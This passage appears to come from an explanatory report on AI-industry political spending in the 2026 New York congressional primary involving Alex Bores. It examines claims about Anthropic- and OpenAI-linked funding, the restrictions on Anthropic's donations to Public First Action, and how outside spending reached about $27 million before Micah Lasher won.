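Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, said that "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to put Bores in Congress (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). Bores's rivals made a similar argument. Schlossberg told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

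The year-end report gives this claim little support. None of the money came from a company, and Anthropic employees supplied about 8% of it at most. The timing also fits the claim poorly, since both houses had passed the RAISE Act four months before Bores had a congressional committee to donate to. Donors may well have wanted to reward him for the bill and encourage more like it, but single-issue donors usually give for such reasons.

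Bores answered that "this isn't one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another". Mission Local reported that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, which is good evidence for his view.

Other parts of Bores's account are weaker. He said the race started with AI megadonors pledging $10 million to stop him, but it started four weeks before they named him, and Anthropic and OpenAI employees were among his first donors. "Ordinary Americans" doesn't describe those employees well. Transformer found that the median Anthropic employee who gave directly to campaigns had given $6,500 in total by the end of March 2026.

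### Anthropic's $20 million

The claim that a company was paying for Bores became more plausible on February 12, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has associated super PACs. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) called the recipient a super PAC. A week later, Bloomberg Government described the committee spending $450,000 to support Bores as "backed by Anthropic".

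Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the money to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later reported. Neither organization had mentioned the restriction when Anthropic announced the gift. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer, which had also assumed the money could be used to influence elections, said the confusion probably helped Public First Action by making it look like a match for Leading the Future.

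The restricted money may still have helped indirectly. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may support candidates as long as this isn't its primary activity, a rule usually taken to mean less than half of its spending. On that reading, spending Anthropic's $20 million on public education could have let the group spend nearly $20 million from other donors on elections. Brad Carson, who runs the group, said it had raised $30 million from other organisations before Anthropic's donation. Transformer wrote that the group might have to keep its election spending well below half, which would reduce the amount Anthropic's money made possible.

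The headline on the article by Brown and colleagues misattributed the money by describing Anthropic as spending $10 million to rescue Bores. In the text, they write more carefully that Anthropic "partly funded" the groups involved.

In July, a month after the primary, Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million and said this time that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local candidate's election. At the end of June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) had reported that the group took in $20 million over ten days, none of it from Anthropic.

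People at Anthropic could still give their own money to super PACs. Daniel Ziegler, an employee, gave the pro-Bores group Dream NYC its first $50,000 and was initially its only donor. That is about seven times what he could have given the campaign. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards. These donations support Vlasto's complaint about Anthropic and its investors more than the year-end report does, but they were personal gifts, like Brockman's $12.5 million to Leading the Future.

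Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor who launched You Can Push Back, pledged about $3.5 million for Bores. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates. Leading the Future, not OpenAI, had made those threats, so Larsen was attributing an OpenAI executive's politics to the company, much as Vlasto did with Anthropic.

### How the spending reached $27 million

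By the end, the groups supporting Bores had spent $19 million, more than twice as much as the groups attacking him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the combined total, which counts spending by AI-related super PACs but excludes the candidates' own campaigns and other outside groups' spending on Lasher.

Lower totals are mostly from earlier dates. The figures Brown and colleagues published six days before the primary add up to about $21 million, including all of Larsen's pledge.

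Most of the money for Bores came very late. Transformer's tracker showed about $5.5 million in early June, and that total more than tripled in about three weeks, while spending against him roughly doubled. On June 16, Bores published an article in The Nation about the $10 million campaign against him. By the next day, Brown and colleagues had reported that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him.

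Leading the Future complained of "5 dark-money super PACs" propping up Bores's campaign, in a statement that appeared in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The term "dark-money" is partly fair, since a super PAC can take money from a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors, but Leading the Future has such a nonprofit too.

Transformer noted that the millions spent against Bores had encouraged other wealthy donors to spend on his behalf. Their support then gave his opponents grounds to call him beholden to billionaires. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that candidates generally want their own campaigns fully funded before any super PAC helps. One reason is that they can't control how a super PAC spends its money.

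The outside money also made direct donations less valuable. In October, Neyman estimated that $3,500 would bring Bores about 12 extra votes. By April he had lowered his estimate to five, or $700 a vote, mainly because Bores and the outside groups had all raised or spent more than he expected.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so spending $19 million to beat him seems strange. "We win either way," Carson said before the vote. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work on policy at Google, told Rogelberg that both sides were partly sending a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that it would go after anyone who regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First Action wanted to show that it would defend them. A victory for Lasher was much less useful for Public First Action's purpose than a victory for Bores.

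Super PACs favouring AI safety had spent nearly $28 million on all 2026 elections by the week of the primary, according to Transformer. If its count and Rogelberg's cover the same groups, about two thirds of the money went to this race.

### The primary

Lasher had been the favourite for months. In April, Neyman gave him a 55% chance, against 30% for Bores and 15% for Schlossberg. Lasher had Nadler's backing and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Given these advantages, nobody can say with confidence that the attacks decided the race. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also cautioned against treating the result as a simple victory for AI super PAC money.

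Lasher won on June 23, 2026, with 39% of the vote in the count Rogelberg reported three days later. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. City & State (2026) reported that Bores congratulated Lasher and told supporters that they had "made a mark that won't soon be forgotten". In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either. He also pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores.
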